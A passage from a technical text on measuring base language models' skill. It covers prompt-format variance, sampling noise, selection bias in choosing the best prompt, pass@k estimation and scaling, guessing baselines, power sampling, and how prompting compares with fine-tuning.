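Model rankings also became more consistent across templates. Among the four open models, the average rank correlation between templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92 on ARC-Challenge, but only from 0.15 to 0.50 on GPQA Diamond. Hua and colleagues' headline figure for GPQA Diamond is 0.90, but it includes three closed models that they could not score by the older method.

A program can sometimes replace the language model as judge. On MATH, a program that simplifies expressions and checks whether two are equivalent gave a rank correlation of 0.96, the same as the language model judge.

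For the multiple-choice tests, though, the comparison changes two things at once, because the models choose among fixed options in one condition and write an answer in the other. In the first condition the models write nothing, so the scoring program can't have missed a correct answer because of unusual wording. The result is better evidence that comparing option probabilities is a fragile test for these models than that the scoring program overlooked their answers.

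All seven models in Hua and colleagues' experiment had also been tuned to follow instructions. A base model may not write an answer that any judge could accept. For example, when no answer was found in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's text, the model usually had not written one. Zhao, Lu, Sclar and their colleagues mostly compared label probabilities, so their figures may overstate how much written answers would vary. Hua and colleagues' experiment cannot show the size of any overstatement for base models.

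Average scores can also stay steady while results on individual questions change. Human annotators marked Gemma-2's answers to 50 GPQA questions under all 12 templates, and the verdict differed between templates on 48% of the questions. From one template to another, gains on some questions roughly offset losses on others.

### Seeds, temperature and hardware

Answers to mathematics problems vary even when the prompt stays the same. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, ran nine tuned models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters 20 times each, changing only the random seed used to sample tokens. Scores varied by up to 15 points on AIME 2024, which has 30 problems worth 3.3 points each, and by up to 13 points on AMC 2023, which has 40 problems.

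Other settings had effects of a similar size. Varying the temperature from 0 to 1 changed accuracy by up to 15 points. Varying top-p, a cutoff that removes the least probable tokens before sampling, changed it by up to 8. Running the same test on different computer clusters changed one model's AIME score by up to 8 points. A 7-billion-parameter model's score differed by 4.5 points between two evaluation programs, although the other model tested scored the same with both.

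Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend averaging at least ten runs on small tests. This reduces the noise from sampling answers, but not the noise from the choice of problems. On a 30-problem test, a model with 20% accuracy can still have a standard error of about 7 points from the choice of problems, however many runs are averaged.

The best sampling temperature can also depend on how many answers the evaluator draws. According to the RLHF Book's lecture slides, *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, a higher temperature can hurt pass@1 but help pass@100, which benefits from variety among the answers. An evaluator who has found the best temperature for single answers should therefore search again before drawing many.

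Published scores for base models reflect the combined effect of all these choices. Wang and colleagues measured 36.0% on MATH-500 for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, before using the better prompts described earlier. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 51.7%, with a standard deviation of 5.5 points over three runs. For the 7-billion-parameter version, Hochlehnert and colleagues got the lower score, 64.3% compared with 72.2% in Wu and colleagues' evaluation. The evaluations differ in several settings, so nobody can attribute the gaps to any one of them. A lower bound requires only the highest score that an evaluator obtained fairly.

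### Picking the best of many prompts

A model's skill relative to a class of prompts is its highest expected score with any prompt in the class, so the best prompt gives the tightest lower bound. The average over prompts is also a valid lower bound, but a looser one. If a model scores 4.3% with one layout and 82.6% with another, the average is about 43%, roughly half of what it scores with the better layout.

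Unfortunately, the highest measured score is partly luck. Suppose an evaluator tries 20 prompts, each with a true accuracy of 50%, and scores each on its own 100 questions. The standard error of each score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{100}} = 0.05$$

or 5 points. The highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution lies about 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected best score is

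$$50 + 1.87 \times 5 \approx 59.3$$

The evaluator would report 59% as a lower bound, although no prompt in the class can beat 50%.

Evaluators usually test every prompt on the same questions, which makes the bias smaller. If the 100 questions happen to be easy, all the scores rise together, and that shared luck doesn't help any prompt beat the others. With a correlation of $\rho$ between the scores of two prompts, the expected excess shrinks to

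$$1.87 \times 5 \times \sqrt{1-\rho}$$

Hua and colleagues' human annotations give a rough idea of $\rho$. Within a test, chance-corrected agreement between templates on whether an answer was right ranged from 0.67 to 0.79. If $\rho$ is in that range, a bias of 4 to 5 points remains. Base models' results may well agree less across prompts, which would make the bias larger.

Using more questions also reduces the bias. In the independent case, it falls from 9 points with 100 questions per prompt to 3 points with 1,000. Trying more prompts increases the bias, but slowly. With 320 equally good formats and 100 questions each, the best score would exceed the true score by more than 14 points.

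In practice, some prompts are better than others. Suppose true accuracies vary around 50% with a standard deviation of 5 points, and measuring each prompt on a separate set of 100 questions adds independent noise with the same standard deviation. The best of 20 measured scores is then about 63% on average, but the prompt that obtained it has an expected true accuracy of only about 57%, so on average half of the apparent 13-point advantage is real.

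The remedy is to choose the prompt on one set of questions and report its score on another. In this example, the score on the second set would average about 57%. The truly best of the 20 prompts would average 59%, but the evaluator will sometimes choose the wrong one, which makes the reported score an underestimate and therefore safe to use as a lower bound.

When questions are scarce, the evaluator can split them in half, choose a prompt on each half, score it on the other half, and average the two scores. The temperature, stopping rule and extractor should be chosen the same way. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend tuning the temperature for each model, but on a test of 30 problems, tuning and scoring on the same problems could easily raise the score by several points through luck.

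### Labels used to choose a prompt

Choosing a prompt this way requires labelled questions, which is a problem for anyone who claims to measure few-shot learning. Lu and colleagues raise this objection, citing a 2021 paper by Perez and colleagues. If an evaluator uses 1,000 labelled questions to choose the order of four examples, the result depends on 1,004 labelled items, and reporting that the model needed only four is misleading.

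Lu and colleagues therefore developed a way to choose an order without extra labels. The model continues each of the 24 prompts and so generates new inputs of the same kind. The program discards the labels the model wrote for them, has the model label all these inputs again under each order, and prefers orders that spread the predictions evenly. If $p_v$ is the share of inputs that receive label $v$, the score for an order is the entropy

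$$-\sum_v p_v \log p_v$$

It is zero when every input gets the same label, which is how most bad orders fail.

On film reviews, this method raised the average accuracy of the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 from 66.8% to 81.8%, compared with 86.1% for orders chosen using the correct labels. The 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 gained much less, going from 78.0% to 80.2%, compared with 89.8% for orders chosen using the labels. The method assumes that the true labels are fairly balanced. If 95% of the inputs belong to one class, a prompt that produces evenly spread predictions is probably poor.

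The objection is weaker against a lower bound on skill, as long as the stated budget includes the labels. Choosing one of 24 orders can pass on at most $\log_2 24 \approx 4.6$ bits of information from the selection set, and choosing one of 320 formats at most 8.3 bits. That is far too little to teach a model arithmetic or sentiment classification. A program that rewrites the prompt over thousands of steps, or selects examples from a large labelled pool, can pass on much more, so some of the skill may come from the search.

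### Reporting the mean, the best or a quantile

Sclar and colleagues cite a 2023 post by Armen Aghajanyan, who found that writing options as "(A)" instead of "A" raised an internal model's MMLU score by 6 to 10 points. He argued that an evaluation should average over all prompts that describe the task. Unlike the best prompt's score, the mean is not inflated by luck in choosing a prompt. But it depends heavily on which prompts the evaluator includes, and adding 20 bad layouts lowers it without changing the model.

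The 90th percentile is the score that a tenth of the prompts exceed. Someone who tries ten random prompts has a $1 - 0.9^{10} = 65\%$ chance of finding at least one above it. The 90th percentile is easier to compare between studies with different numbers of prompts than the best score is, because its estimate stabilizes as the evaluator tries more prompts, while the expected best score keeps rising.

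Applied to the earlier example of 20 equally good prompts with independent errors, the three summaries behave as follows:

| Summary | What it estimates | Expected value when every prompt's true accuracy is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | the result of one random prompt | 50% |
| 90th percentile | the result of a modest search | about 56% |
| Best | the result of the full search | about 59% |

The quantile is also too high here, because measurement noise spreads the scores out at both ends. Scoring on fresh questions corrects this, as it does for the best score.

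Sclar and colleagues recommend reporting the whole range of scores across prompt formats. They use "lower-bound performance" for the bottom of that range, the worst result an ordinary user might get from a reasonable format. That figure is useful to a company putting a model into a product, but a lower bound on the model's skill comes from the top of the range. To establish that bound, an evaluator should report the best prompt's score on fresh questions, the number of prompts tried, and the number of labelled questions used to choose among them.

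## Drawing many samples: best-of-n and pass@k

An evaluator who has settled on a prompt can search further by drawing many answers to each question. If $r(x, y)$ is the selector's score for answer $y$ to question $x$, best-of-n returns

$$y^* = \arg\max_{y \in \{y_1, \dots, y_n\}} r(x, y)$$

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes best-of-n sampling with a trained scorer. Pass@k differs only in its scorer, which gives 1 to a correct answer and 0 to a wrong one.

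Suppose ten answers to the bakery problem include 54 three times, 84 six times and 42 once. With the answer key, the problem counts as solved. A vote returns 84 and fails. Since no selector can return a correct answer that isn't in the pool, pass@k is an upper limit on every best-of-k score from the same samples. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, call the share of problems with a correct answer in the pool *coverage*, and the ability to find that answer *precision*. (This is a different Brown from the GPT-3 paper's.)

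### Estimating pass@k

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers to a problem is correct. Drawing only k answers per problem gives a noisy estimate, because each problem yields a single yes or no. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, drew 200 answers per problem and used all of them to estimate pass@k for k up to 100. They tested Codex, a family of OpenAI models fine-tuned on public code, but the method works for any model.

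Suppose $c$ of the $n$ answers are correct. There are $\binom{n}{k}$ ways to choose $k$ answers from the pool, and $\binom{n-c}{k}$ of them contain only wrong answers. The share of choices with at least one correct answer is therefore

$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

Any $k$ of the $n$ independent answers are also independent, so the probability that at least one of them is correct is exactly pass@k. The estimator averages over all choices of $k$ answers, which leaves the expected value at pass@k, so it is unbiased. The benchmark score is the average of these estimates over all problems.

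With 4 correct answers in 200 and $k = 10$, most of the factors cancel:

$$1 - \frac{\binom{196}{10}}{\binom{200}{10}} = 1 - \frac{190 \times 189 \times 188 \times 187}{200 \times 199 \times 198 \times 197} \approx 0.187$$

Chen and colleagues show that putting the observed success rate into $1-(1-p)^k$ underestimates pass@k on average, which makes a lower bound needlessly loose. With the observed rate of 4/200 = 2%, the formula gives 0.183 for $k = 10$, close to the unbiased estimate, but for $k = 100$ it gives 0.87 where the unbiased estimator gives 0.94. The bias arises because $(1-p)^k$ curves upward, so random error in the observed rate raises its average and lowers the average estimate of pass@k. If the true success rate is 1%, pass@100 is 63%, but the formula applied to the rate observed in 100 samples gives only 47% on average.

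An unbiased estimate can still be imprecise. When $n = k$, a single lucky answer moves the estimate for a problem from 0 to 1, so evaluators should draw more than k samples where they can afford to. They can also spend the samples unevenly. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) derives the best allocation for the shortcut formula, with a budget for each problem proportional to

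$$\sqrt{p(1-p)^{2k-1}}$$

This peaks at $p = 1/(2k)$. For pass@100, problems the model solves about once in 200 tries are worth the most samples, because easier problems are almost certain to be solved within 100 tries.

### Temperature and variety

For a Codex model with 679 million parameters, Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100.

The earlier bakery probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at $T=1$ show why. Suppose the right answer has probability 0.6 in one version of the problem and 0.3 in another. Lowering the temperature makes the most likely answer even more likely, whether or not it is right. Averaged over the two versions, pass@1 is 49% at $T = 0.5$ and 40% at $T = 2$, while pass@10 rises from 94% to 99%. Ten tries solve the first version at almost any temperature, but in the second the right answer is not the most likely one, so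 a higher temperature makes it more likely to appear. In a long solution, however, every token is an opportunity for error, so beyond some point raising the temperature only produces more nonsense.

### How the share of solved problems grows

Chen and colleagues also tested two open base models on HumanEval. GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, solved 11.6% of the problems with one sample and 27.7% with 100, while the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo went from 6.4% to 21.3%. Brown and colleagues drew up to 10,000 samples per problem. On 128 MATH problems, the base model Pythia-160M solved 0.27% with one sample and 57% with 10,000. Over the same range, Gemma-2B went from 0.02% to 7.1% on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems.

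More recently, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, drew 512 answers from two Qwen3 base models for each of the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and the last row gives the score from guessing uniformly among them.

| pass@k on AIME 2022–2025 (%) | k = 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 10.3 | 20.8 | 31.0 | 43.3 | 52.5 | 61.6 |
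| Qwen3-8B-Base | 19.8 | 27.3 | 38.6 | 50.2 | 58.1 | 68.3 |
| Uniform guessing | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 6.2 | 12.0 | 22.6 |

Neither model's curve has levelled off at 256 samples, but luck also matters most in the last doubling, from 128 to 256. With those 128 extra tries, a uniform guesser would solve 12% of the problems that the smaller model had not solved in its first 128, or 5.7% of the whole test. The smaller model gained 9.1 percentage points, so guessing could account for more than half of that gain.

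These curves rise more slowly than the arithmetic for a single problem would suggest. A problem with a 10% success rate stays unsolved after 10 tries with probability 35%, and after 100 tries with probability 0.003%. On any one problem, the failure rate falls exponentially. Averaged over a test, Brown and colleagues found that a power law often fits better:

$$-\log(\text{pass@}k) \approx a k^{-b}$$

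When pass@k is close to 1, the left side is approximately the failure rate.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explain the difference by the spread of difficulty. Suppose success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average failure rate is then

$$\int_0^1 (1-p)^k \, dp = \frac{1}{k+1}$$

which is a power law for large k, even though every problem in the average follows an exponential. After k tries, the model has probably solved the problems with success rates well above $1/k$, and most of what remains lies below that level. The number of such problems shrinks only as fast as the distribution thins out near zero. If its density there is $C p^{b-1}$, substituting $z = pk$ in the integral gives a failure rate that approaches

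$$C\,\Gamma(b)\,k^{-b}$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) gives a short version of this derivation for a perfect verifier. Schaeffer and colleagues also prove the converse under mild conditions, so a power law in the average implies this shape near zero. With $b = 0.5$, cutting the failure rate tenfold takes a hundred times as many samples.

They checked the explanation on the Pythia models' answers to the 128 MATH problems. Each problem's curve was exponential, and the distribution of success rates had the required tail. They also used that distribution to forecast pass@k at larger k. In tests on synthetic data, this method estimated the exponent $b$ with about one-tenth the relative error of fitting a line to the pass@k curve.

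Such a forecast still assumes, without direct evidence, that the model has some chance of solving every problem. With 10,000 samples per problem, a success rate of one in a million usually looks the same as zero. If the model has no realistic chance on some problems, the true curve flattens out below 100% while the fitted power law continues upward.

### What 256 failures prove

If each answer is correct with probability $p$, the chance of $n$ failures in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit on $p$ is the value at which that chance drops to 5%:

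$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For $n = 256$, this is 1.16%. A model that has failed a problem 256 times may therefore still solve it about once in 86 tries, and at that rate the next 256 answers would include a correct one with 95% probability. The corresponding success rate is 17% for 16 failures and 0.03% for 10,000.

The limit is also weaker when it covers many problems at once. If a model fails every attempt on 40 problems, an evaluator who wants 95% confidence in all 40 limits together can allow each one only a 0.125% chance of error, which raises the limit for 256 samples per problem to 2.6%. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) proposes a Bayesian measure instead, reported with credible intervals. For a single problem, the Bayesian method gives nearly the same 95% limit, about 1.2% after 256 failures, if all success rates are assumed equally likely at the start.

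Neither calculation accounts for the effect of changing the prompt. When Zhang and colleagues forced Qwen3-4B-Base to begin its answers with "Alright", as its RLVR-trained version often does, pass@16 on the AIME rose from 30% to 35%. They caution that pass@k with a finite number of samples doesn't identify every line of reasoning a model can produce.

### Lucky answers

A success can also be uninformative. A program that guesses uniformly among $m$ possible answers solves a problem within $k$ tries with probability

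$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{m}\right)^k$$

On a multiple-choice question with four options, that is 99% for 16 tries. With 30 possible answers, it is 97% for 100 tries.

The second case is close to one that Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pass@k*, describe. They used a set of probability problems from OMEGA, a collection of generated mathematics problems. The correct answers in the test set took only 30 different values. Given $2^{13} = 8{,}192$ tries per problem, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved every one. So would a uniform guesser, almost certainly, and the perfect score is therefore no evidence of skill at probability. (The paper calls this model the base because RLVR started from it, but developers had already tuned it to follow instructions.)

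Dragoi and colleagues propose a measure that demands a minimum success rate. If $p_i$ is the model's success rate on problem $i$ and there are $N$ problems, then

$$\text{Cover@}\tau = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{p_i \ge \tau\}$$

In other words, it is the share of problems on which at least a fraction $\tau$ of the answers are correct. Suppose one model solves every problem half the time, and another always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 50%. At $\tau = 0.2$ the share is 100% for the first model and 50% for the second, but at $\tau = 0.8$ it drops to zero for the first and stays at 50% for the second.

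Pass@k turns out to be a weighted average of Cover@τ over all thresholds:

$$\text{pass@}k = \int_0^1 k(1-\tau)^{k-1}\,\text{Cover@}\tau \, d\tau$$

For $k = 1$, the weights are equal. For $k = 100$, half the weight falls on thresholds below 0.7%, so the score depends mostly on whether the model ever succeeds rather than how often.

On five OMEGA tasks with problems unlike those used for RLVR, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had a pass@1 of 8.3%. It covered 14.9% of the problems at $\tau = 0.2$ but only 1.1% at $\tau = 0.8$. On the harder version of the probability task, its coverage was already falling sharply at $\tau = 0.025$. If the answers there take about 30 values, as in the easier version, uniform guessing would be right more often than the model on many of the problems.

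A fixed threshold doesn't separate skill from luck well, though. At $\tau = 0.2$, uniform guessing passes every question on a four-option test, because it succeeds 25% of the time. The same threshold rejects a 200-token program that the model writes correctly once in 100 tries, even though random guessing would almost never produce it. Comparing the model with a random guesser, as described earlier, is a better test for luck. Cover@τ is more useful as a lower bound on what a user can rely on.

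Uniform guessing is a weak baseline because models learn which answers are common. A stronger baseline would be the model's success rate when the prompt hides the numbers in the problem. Some researchers count an answer only if the reasoning behind it is valid. Brown and colleagues read 105 correct solutions by Llama-3-8B-Instruct to GSM8K problems and judged the reasoning valid in over 90% of them, including 11 of the 15 from problems the model solved at most 10% of the time.

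### What the selector adds

Picking one of $n$ answers, like picking one of $n$ prompts, supplies at most $\log_2 n$ bits of information, which is 6.6 bits for 100 answers and 13.3 bits for 10,000. How much this matters depends on how much information the answer contains.

An AIME answer is one of 1,000 numbers, so it contains about 10 bits. With 10,000 samples, the selector could in principle supply all 10 bits. If a model gives the right answer 1% of the time, ten times as often as a uniform guesser, finding it takes about 100 samples, so the answer key contributes about 6.6 bits and the model 3.3. Specifying a particular 200-token program, with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, takes about 3,300 bits. Even if many different programs would pass the tests, the 6.6 bits from choosing among 100 candidates are a tiny part of the information needed.

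Most users have no answer key, and other ways of choosing among samples improve results much less. Chen and colleagues drew 100 programs per HumanEval problem from a version of Codex with additional training on standalone functions. A single sample solved 37.7% of the problems. Picking a program that passed the tests solved 77.5%, and picking the one with the highest average log-probability per token solved 44.5%. Ranking by the model's confidence therefore gave about a sixth of the improvement that the tests gave.

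Drawing more samples does not close this gap. When Brown and colleagues drew 10,000 answers per MATH problem from Llama-3-8B-Instruct instead of 100, coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. They tried selecting an answer by a vote, by a trained scorer, and by a vote weighted by the scorer. Over the same increase in samples, the method that improved most went from 40.5% to 41.4%.

A vote stops improving because it settles on the most common answer. Suppose the model gives 84 with probability 0.6, the correct answer 54 with probability 0.3, and something else with probability 0.1. One sample is right 30% of the time. A vote among three is right 25% of the time, breaking ties at random, and a vote among thousands is almost never right. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports this effect for small models on hard science problems, comparing votes among 64 answers with single answers. Neither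 the agreement among answers nor the model's uncertainty about its tokens predicted which problems were safe to vote on.

The number of correct answers is not enough to predict the result of a vote. If four of ten answers are correct, the correct answer wins when the six wrong ones are all different and loses when they all agree. Gui, Chen and Shen (2026) make this point in *Which Answers Agree?* about evaluation logs that record only whether each answer was right. Such logs are enough to compute pass@k, but generally only enough to bound the accuracy of a vote.

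With a trained scorer, a larger n can make the chosen answer worse, because each additional answer is another chance to find one that the scorer overrates. Test suites have a similar problem. If each sample has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a wrong program that passes the tests by accident, there is a 63% chance of getting at least one such program in 1,000 samples. Test suites also reject correct programs. Brown and colleagues ran the tests for 122 CodeContests problems on solutions that the dataset lists as correct, and some of those solutions failed for 35 of the problems. As with answer extractors, false rejections only loosen the lower bound, but false passes can invalidate it.

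### Is success at large k trivial?

The formula that turns a model's raw scores into probabilities never gives exactly zero, so every text has some probability, including a correct solution to any solvable problem. As Brown and colleagues acknowledge, a model that gives every text a non-zero probability reaches perfect coverage with unlimited samples. UNIFORM, the generator that picks its tokens at random, does too. A critic can conclude that success is inevitable at large enough k and shows nothing about the model.

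The conclusion is right for unlimited sampling, but evaluators can draw only a limited number of samples. An even chance of success takes about $0.69/p$ samples. For a model that writes a particular program with probability 1%, that is 69 samples. For UNIFORM and a 200-token program, it is about $7 \times 10^{999}$, more than any computer could ever draw. The definition of skill includes a budget $B$ because the number of samples needed can fall anywhere between these extremes. Pass@10,000 with 500-token solutions measures what the model can do with five million tokens per question and a perfect checker.

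A large k does not guarantee success in practice. None of the eight Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, solved any CodeContests problem with 10,000 tries per problem. Brown and colleagues suspect that the models had seen too little code. Pythia-160M solved 57% of MATH problems with the same number of tries, but a MATH answer is often a small whole number that a weak model can guess, unlike a working program. Without a guessing baseline, the 57% is poor evidence of mathematical skill.

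Common sampling settings also make the critic's premise false, because any text containing a token excluded by the top-p cutoff has a probability of exactly zero. Chen et al. and Zhang et al. both sampled with a top-p of 0.95. Their coverage could therefore level off below 100% no matter how many samples they drew, and where it did so would depend partly on the cutoff.

### Sampling likelier texts without a checker

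A model's own probabilities can also change which answers it produces in the first place. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, draw answers from a sharpened version of the base model's distribution, using no training, answer key or scorer. They raise the probability of each complete text to a power $\alpha$ and rescale:

$$\pi_\alpha(y \mid x) = \frac{p(y \mid x)^\alpha}{\sum_{y'} p(y' \mid x)^\alpha}$$

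With $\alpha = 1$ this is the original model, and larger values favour texts that were already likely.

Lowering the temperature looks similar but sharpens one token at a time, without regard to what follows. In an example adapted from theirs, a model starts its solution to the bakery problem with "7" 45% of the time and then always reaches 54. It starts with "The" 55% of the time and then splits evenly between two wrong solutions, at 27.5% each. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities of the first token, which favours "The" and lowers the chance of the right answer to 40%. Squaring the probabilities of the complete texts raises that chance to 57%, because the correct text is the most likely of the three.

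Nobody can compute the sum over all possible texts, so Karan and Du use a Markov chain Monte Carlo method, which draws approximate samples by repeatedly revising a text:

1. The program extends the text by a block of 192 tokens.
2. It picks a random position in the text so far and regenerates everything after it, turning text $y$ into a candidate $y'$.
3. It accepts the candidate with the probability below, and otherwise keeps the old text.
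4. After ten rounds of the last two steps, it moves on to the next block.

$$\min\left\{1, \frac{p(y')^\alpha \, q(y \mid y')}{p(y)^\alpha \, q(y' \mid y)}\right\}$$

Here $q(y' \mid y)$ is the chance that regeneration turns $y$ into $y'$. Dividing by it corrects for regeneration already producing likely texts more often. For an average solution of 679 tokens, the procedure generates almost nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling, but it outputs only one answer.

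The table gives results for Karan and Du's two base models with $\alpha = 4$. It omits their third model, which was already instruction-tuned. The RLVR versions were trained on MATH problems.

| Model and test | Plain sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
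| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GPQA Diamond | 27.8 | 35.3 | 38.9 | 39.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GPQA Diamond | 27.8 | 30.3 | 31.8 | 35.4 |

Power sampling comes close to RLVR on mathematics and beats it on code. But in every row, a low temperature alone provides more than 60% of the gain over plain sampling. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's starting score on MATH-500 is also lower than the 72.2% that Wu and colleagues measured. Some of the gain there may be better recall of memorised problems, since a model assigns high probability to text it has memorised.

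Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with newer models, using standard sampling at a temperature of 0.6 as the baseline. On MATH-500, power sampling added 2.4 to 3.5 points for three base models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. With eight answers per problem, Qwen3-4B-Base solved 400 of the 500 problems using power sampling and 408 using standard sampling. Power sampling therefore made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve, but didn't extend the range of problems it could solve.

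On AIME 2024 and 2025, the sampler gave no consistent gain, and Qwen3-8B-Base did slightly better without it. The share of answers with no final result rose from 12.2% to 22.4%, and the share that ended in repetition from 6.7% to 13.1%. Repeated text is highly predictable, so a method that favors likely text will tend to produce it. Zhang and colleagues limited all answers to 8,192 tokens, and the sampler might do better with more revision steps on texts of that length.

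The reason the method helps is unsettled. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) argues that the benefit comes from searching for high-probability texts and not from accurately sampling the sharpened distribution. If so, faster searches might work just as well. *Power-SMC* (2026) targets the same distribution by building many texts in parallel, and reports comparable accuracy at 7 to 40 times the speed.

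Either way, the method depends on likely texts being correct. *When are likely answers right?* (2026) tested Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and found that this link varied between datasets and models. For the tuned versions, likelier answers were consistently more often right. For the base versions, the link was weaker, and on IFEval, the test of checkable instructions, likelier answers were more often wrong. Length is part of the problem, as it is when scoring the full text of answer options. Chen and colleagues found that choosing the program with the highest total log-probability could be slightly worse than choosing at random, but that the average log-probability per token was a useful guide.

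Sharpening can also make voting less accurate. Suppose the correct answer has a probability of 40% and two wrong answers have 30% each. If sharpening raises the correct answer to 45% but moves one wrong answer to 50% and the other to 5%, a single sample is right more often, but a vote over many samples now picks the wrong answer. *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (2026) reports this pattern: the total probability of correct answers rises while their margin over competing answers shrinks.

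Arzhantsev, Sakhi and Chopin (2026), in *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening*, propose sharpening the probabilities of final answers instead of whole texts. The difference shows in a reversed version of the bakery example, where the 45% text ends in 84 and both 27.5% texts reach the correct answer, 54, by different routes. Squaring the probabilities of the texts lowers the chance of a correct answer from 55% to 43%. Adding up the probabilities for each answer, then squaring the totals, raises it to 60%. Arzhantsev and colleagues report better results than standard power sampling on mathematics and coding tests, at a small fraction of the running time.

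## How large the gap to fine-tuned performance is

Fine-tuning usually produces higher scores than prompting or sampling, which don't change the model's weights. When both scores come from the same model, the gap between them indicates how loose the prompted lower bound may be. The GPT-3 comparison on SuperGLUE doesn't meet this condition because its scores come from different models.

### Measuring the gap

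Let $Z$ be a model's score with a plain prompt, $P$ its score with the best prompt an evaluator has found, and $F$ its score after fine-tuning. The gap in points is $F-P$. The fraction of the fine-tuning gain that the prompt recovers is

$$R = \frac{P-Z}{F-Z}$$

These measures can rank tasks in opposite orders, as in an invented example:

| Task | Plain prompt | Best prompt | Fine-tuned | Gap in points | Gain recovered |
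|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word problems | 10 | 70 | 90 | 20 | 75% |
| Sorting reviews | 60 | 62 | 70 | 8 | 20% |

Few-shot prompting falls short of fine-tuning by more points on word problems than on reviews, but on reviews it provides a smaller fraction of the gain from fine-tuning, only a fifth. An evaluator needs the gap in points to know how far a score understates skill. The fraction is more useful for deciding whether a prompt can replace fine-tuning.

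The fraction also depends on the plain prompt's score. If the plain prompt had scored 40 on the reviews instead of 60, the same best prompt would recover 73% of the gain. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) avoids this by dividing a partly trained model's score by the fully trained one's, without subtracting a starting score. For the prompts in the table, that ratio is 78% for word problems and 89% for reviews, but it includes points the model already scored with the plain prompt.

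Wang and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 36.0% on MATH-500 with the plain prompt, 59.0% with one worked example, and 73.6% after RLVR. The worked example recovers 61% of the gain from RLVR and leaves a gap of 14.6 points. An evaluator who used only the plain prompt would report a gap of 37.6 points.

### Same model, same examples

A model prompted with five examples is at a disadvantage against one trained on 50,000. In *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning*, Liu, Tam and colleagues (2022) limited training to the 20 to 70 examples per task that GPT-3 had received in its prompts. Their method, which adds a small set of learned numbers that rescale signals inside the network, beat few-shot prompting of models up to 16 times larger. But they applied it to T0, which other researchers had already fine-tuned on a large mixture of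 tasks, so the comparison matched the number of examples per task but not the models.

*Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning* (2023) compared few-shot prompting and fine-tuning on the same models. It found that prompting often did no better than fine-tuning on test data unlike the examples, contrary to what earlier work had suggested.

Another problem with natural-language tests is that a model may already know the task. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Das and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses invented languages. A small grammar generates strings of symbols such as digits by replacing a start symbol with other symbols according to random rules until only digits remain. The model receives sample strings without instructions, either in its prompt or as training data. It then has to assign a lower loss (a higher probability per token) to new grammatical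 strings than to strings that one edit has made ungrammatical. The score is the AUC, which is the chance that a random grammatical string gets a lower loss than a random ungrammatical one, so guessing gives 0.5.

Ghosh and colleagues tested 18 models with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters, none of them instruction-tuned. After fine-tuning on enough strings (for example, 512), every model scored above 0.99. With up to 32 strings in the prompt, model-family averages ranged from 0.59 for Llama 3 to 0.78 for Qwen and Mistral. These results use different amounts of data, but with equal numbers of strings, fine-tuning still usually scored higher, and its lead grew with the number of strings. Prompting came close for Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B.

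The choice of symbols mattered more for prompting than for fine-tuning. When Ghosh and colleagues built the same language from tokens that Qwen2.5-7B had barely seen in pretraining, the model's prompted score was lower than on any other version of the language, but fine-tuning still worked well. Fine-tuning's advantage did not extend to languages with altered grammar rules. On those, the two methods did about equally well and succeeded only on the language closest to the one in the examples.

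No model had seen these grammars before, so each had to learn them from the prompt or from fine-tuning. The gap therefore measures how much more a model learns from weight updates than from reading the same strings in a prompt. It gives little evidence about skills the model already had but the prompt failed to elicit.

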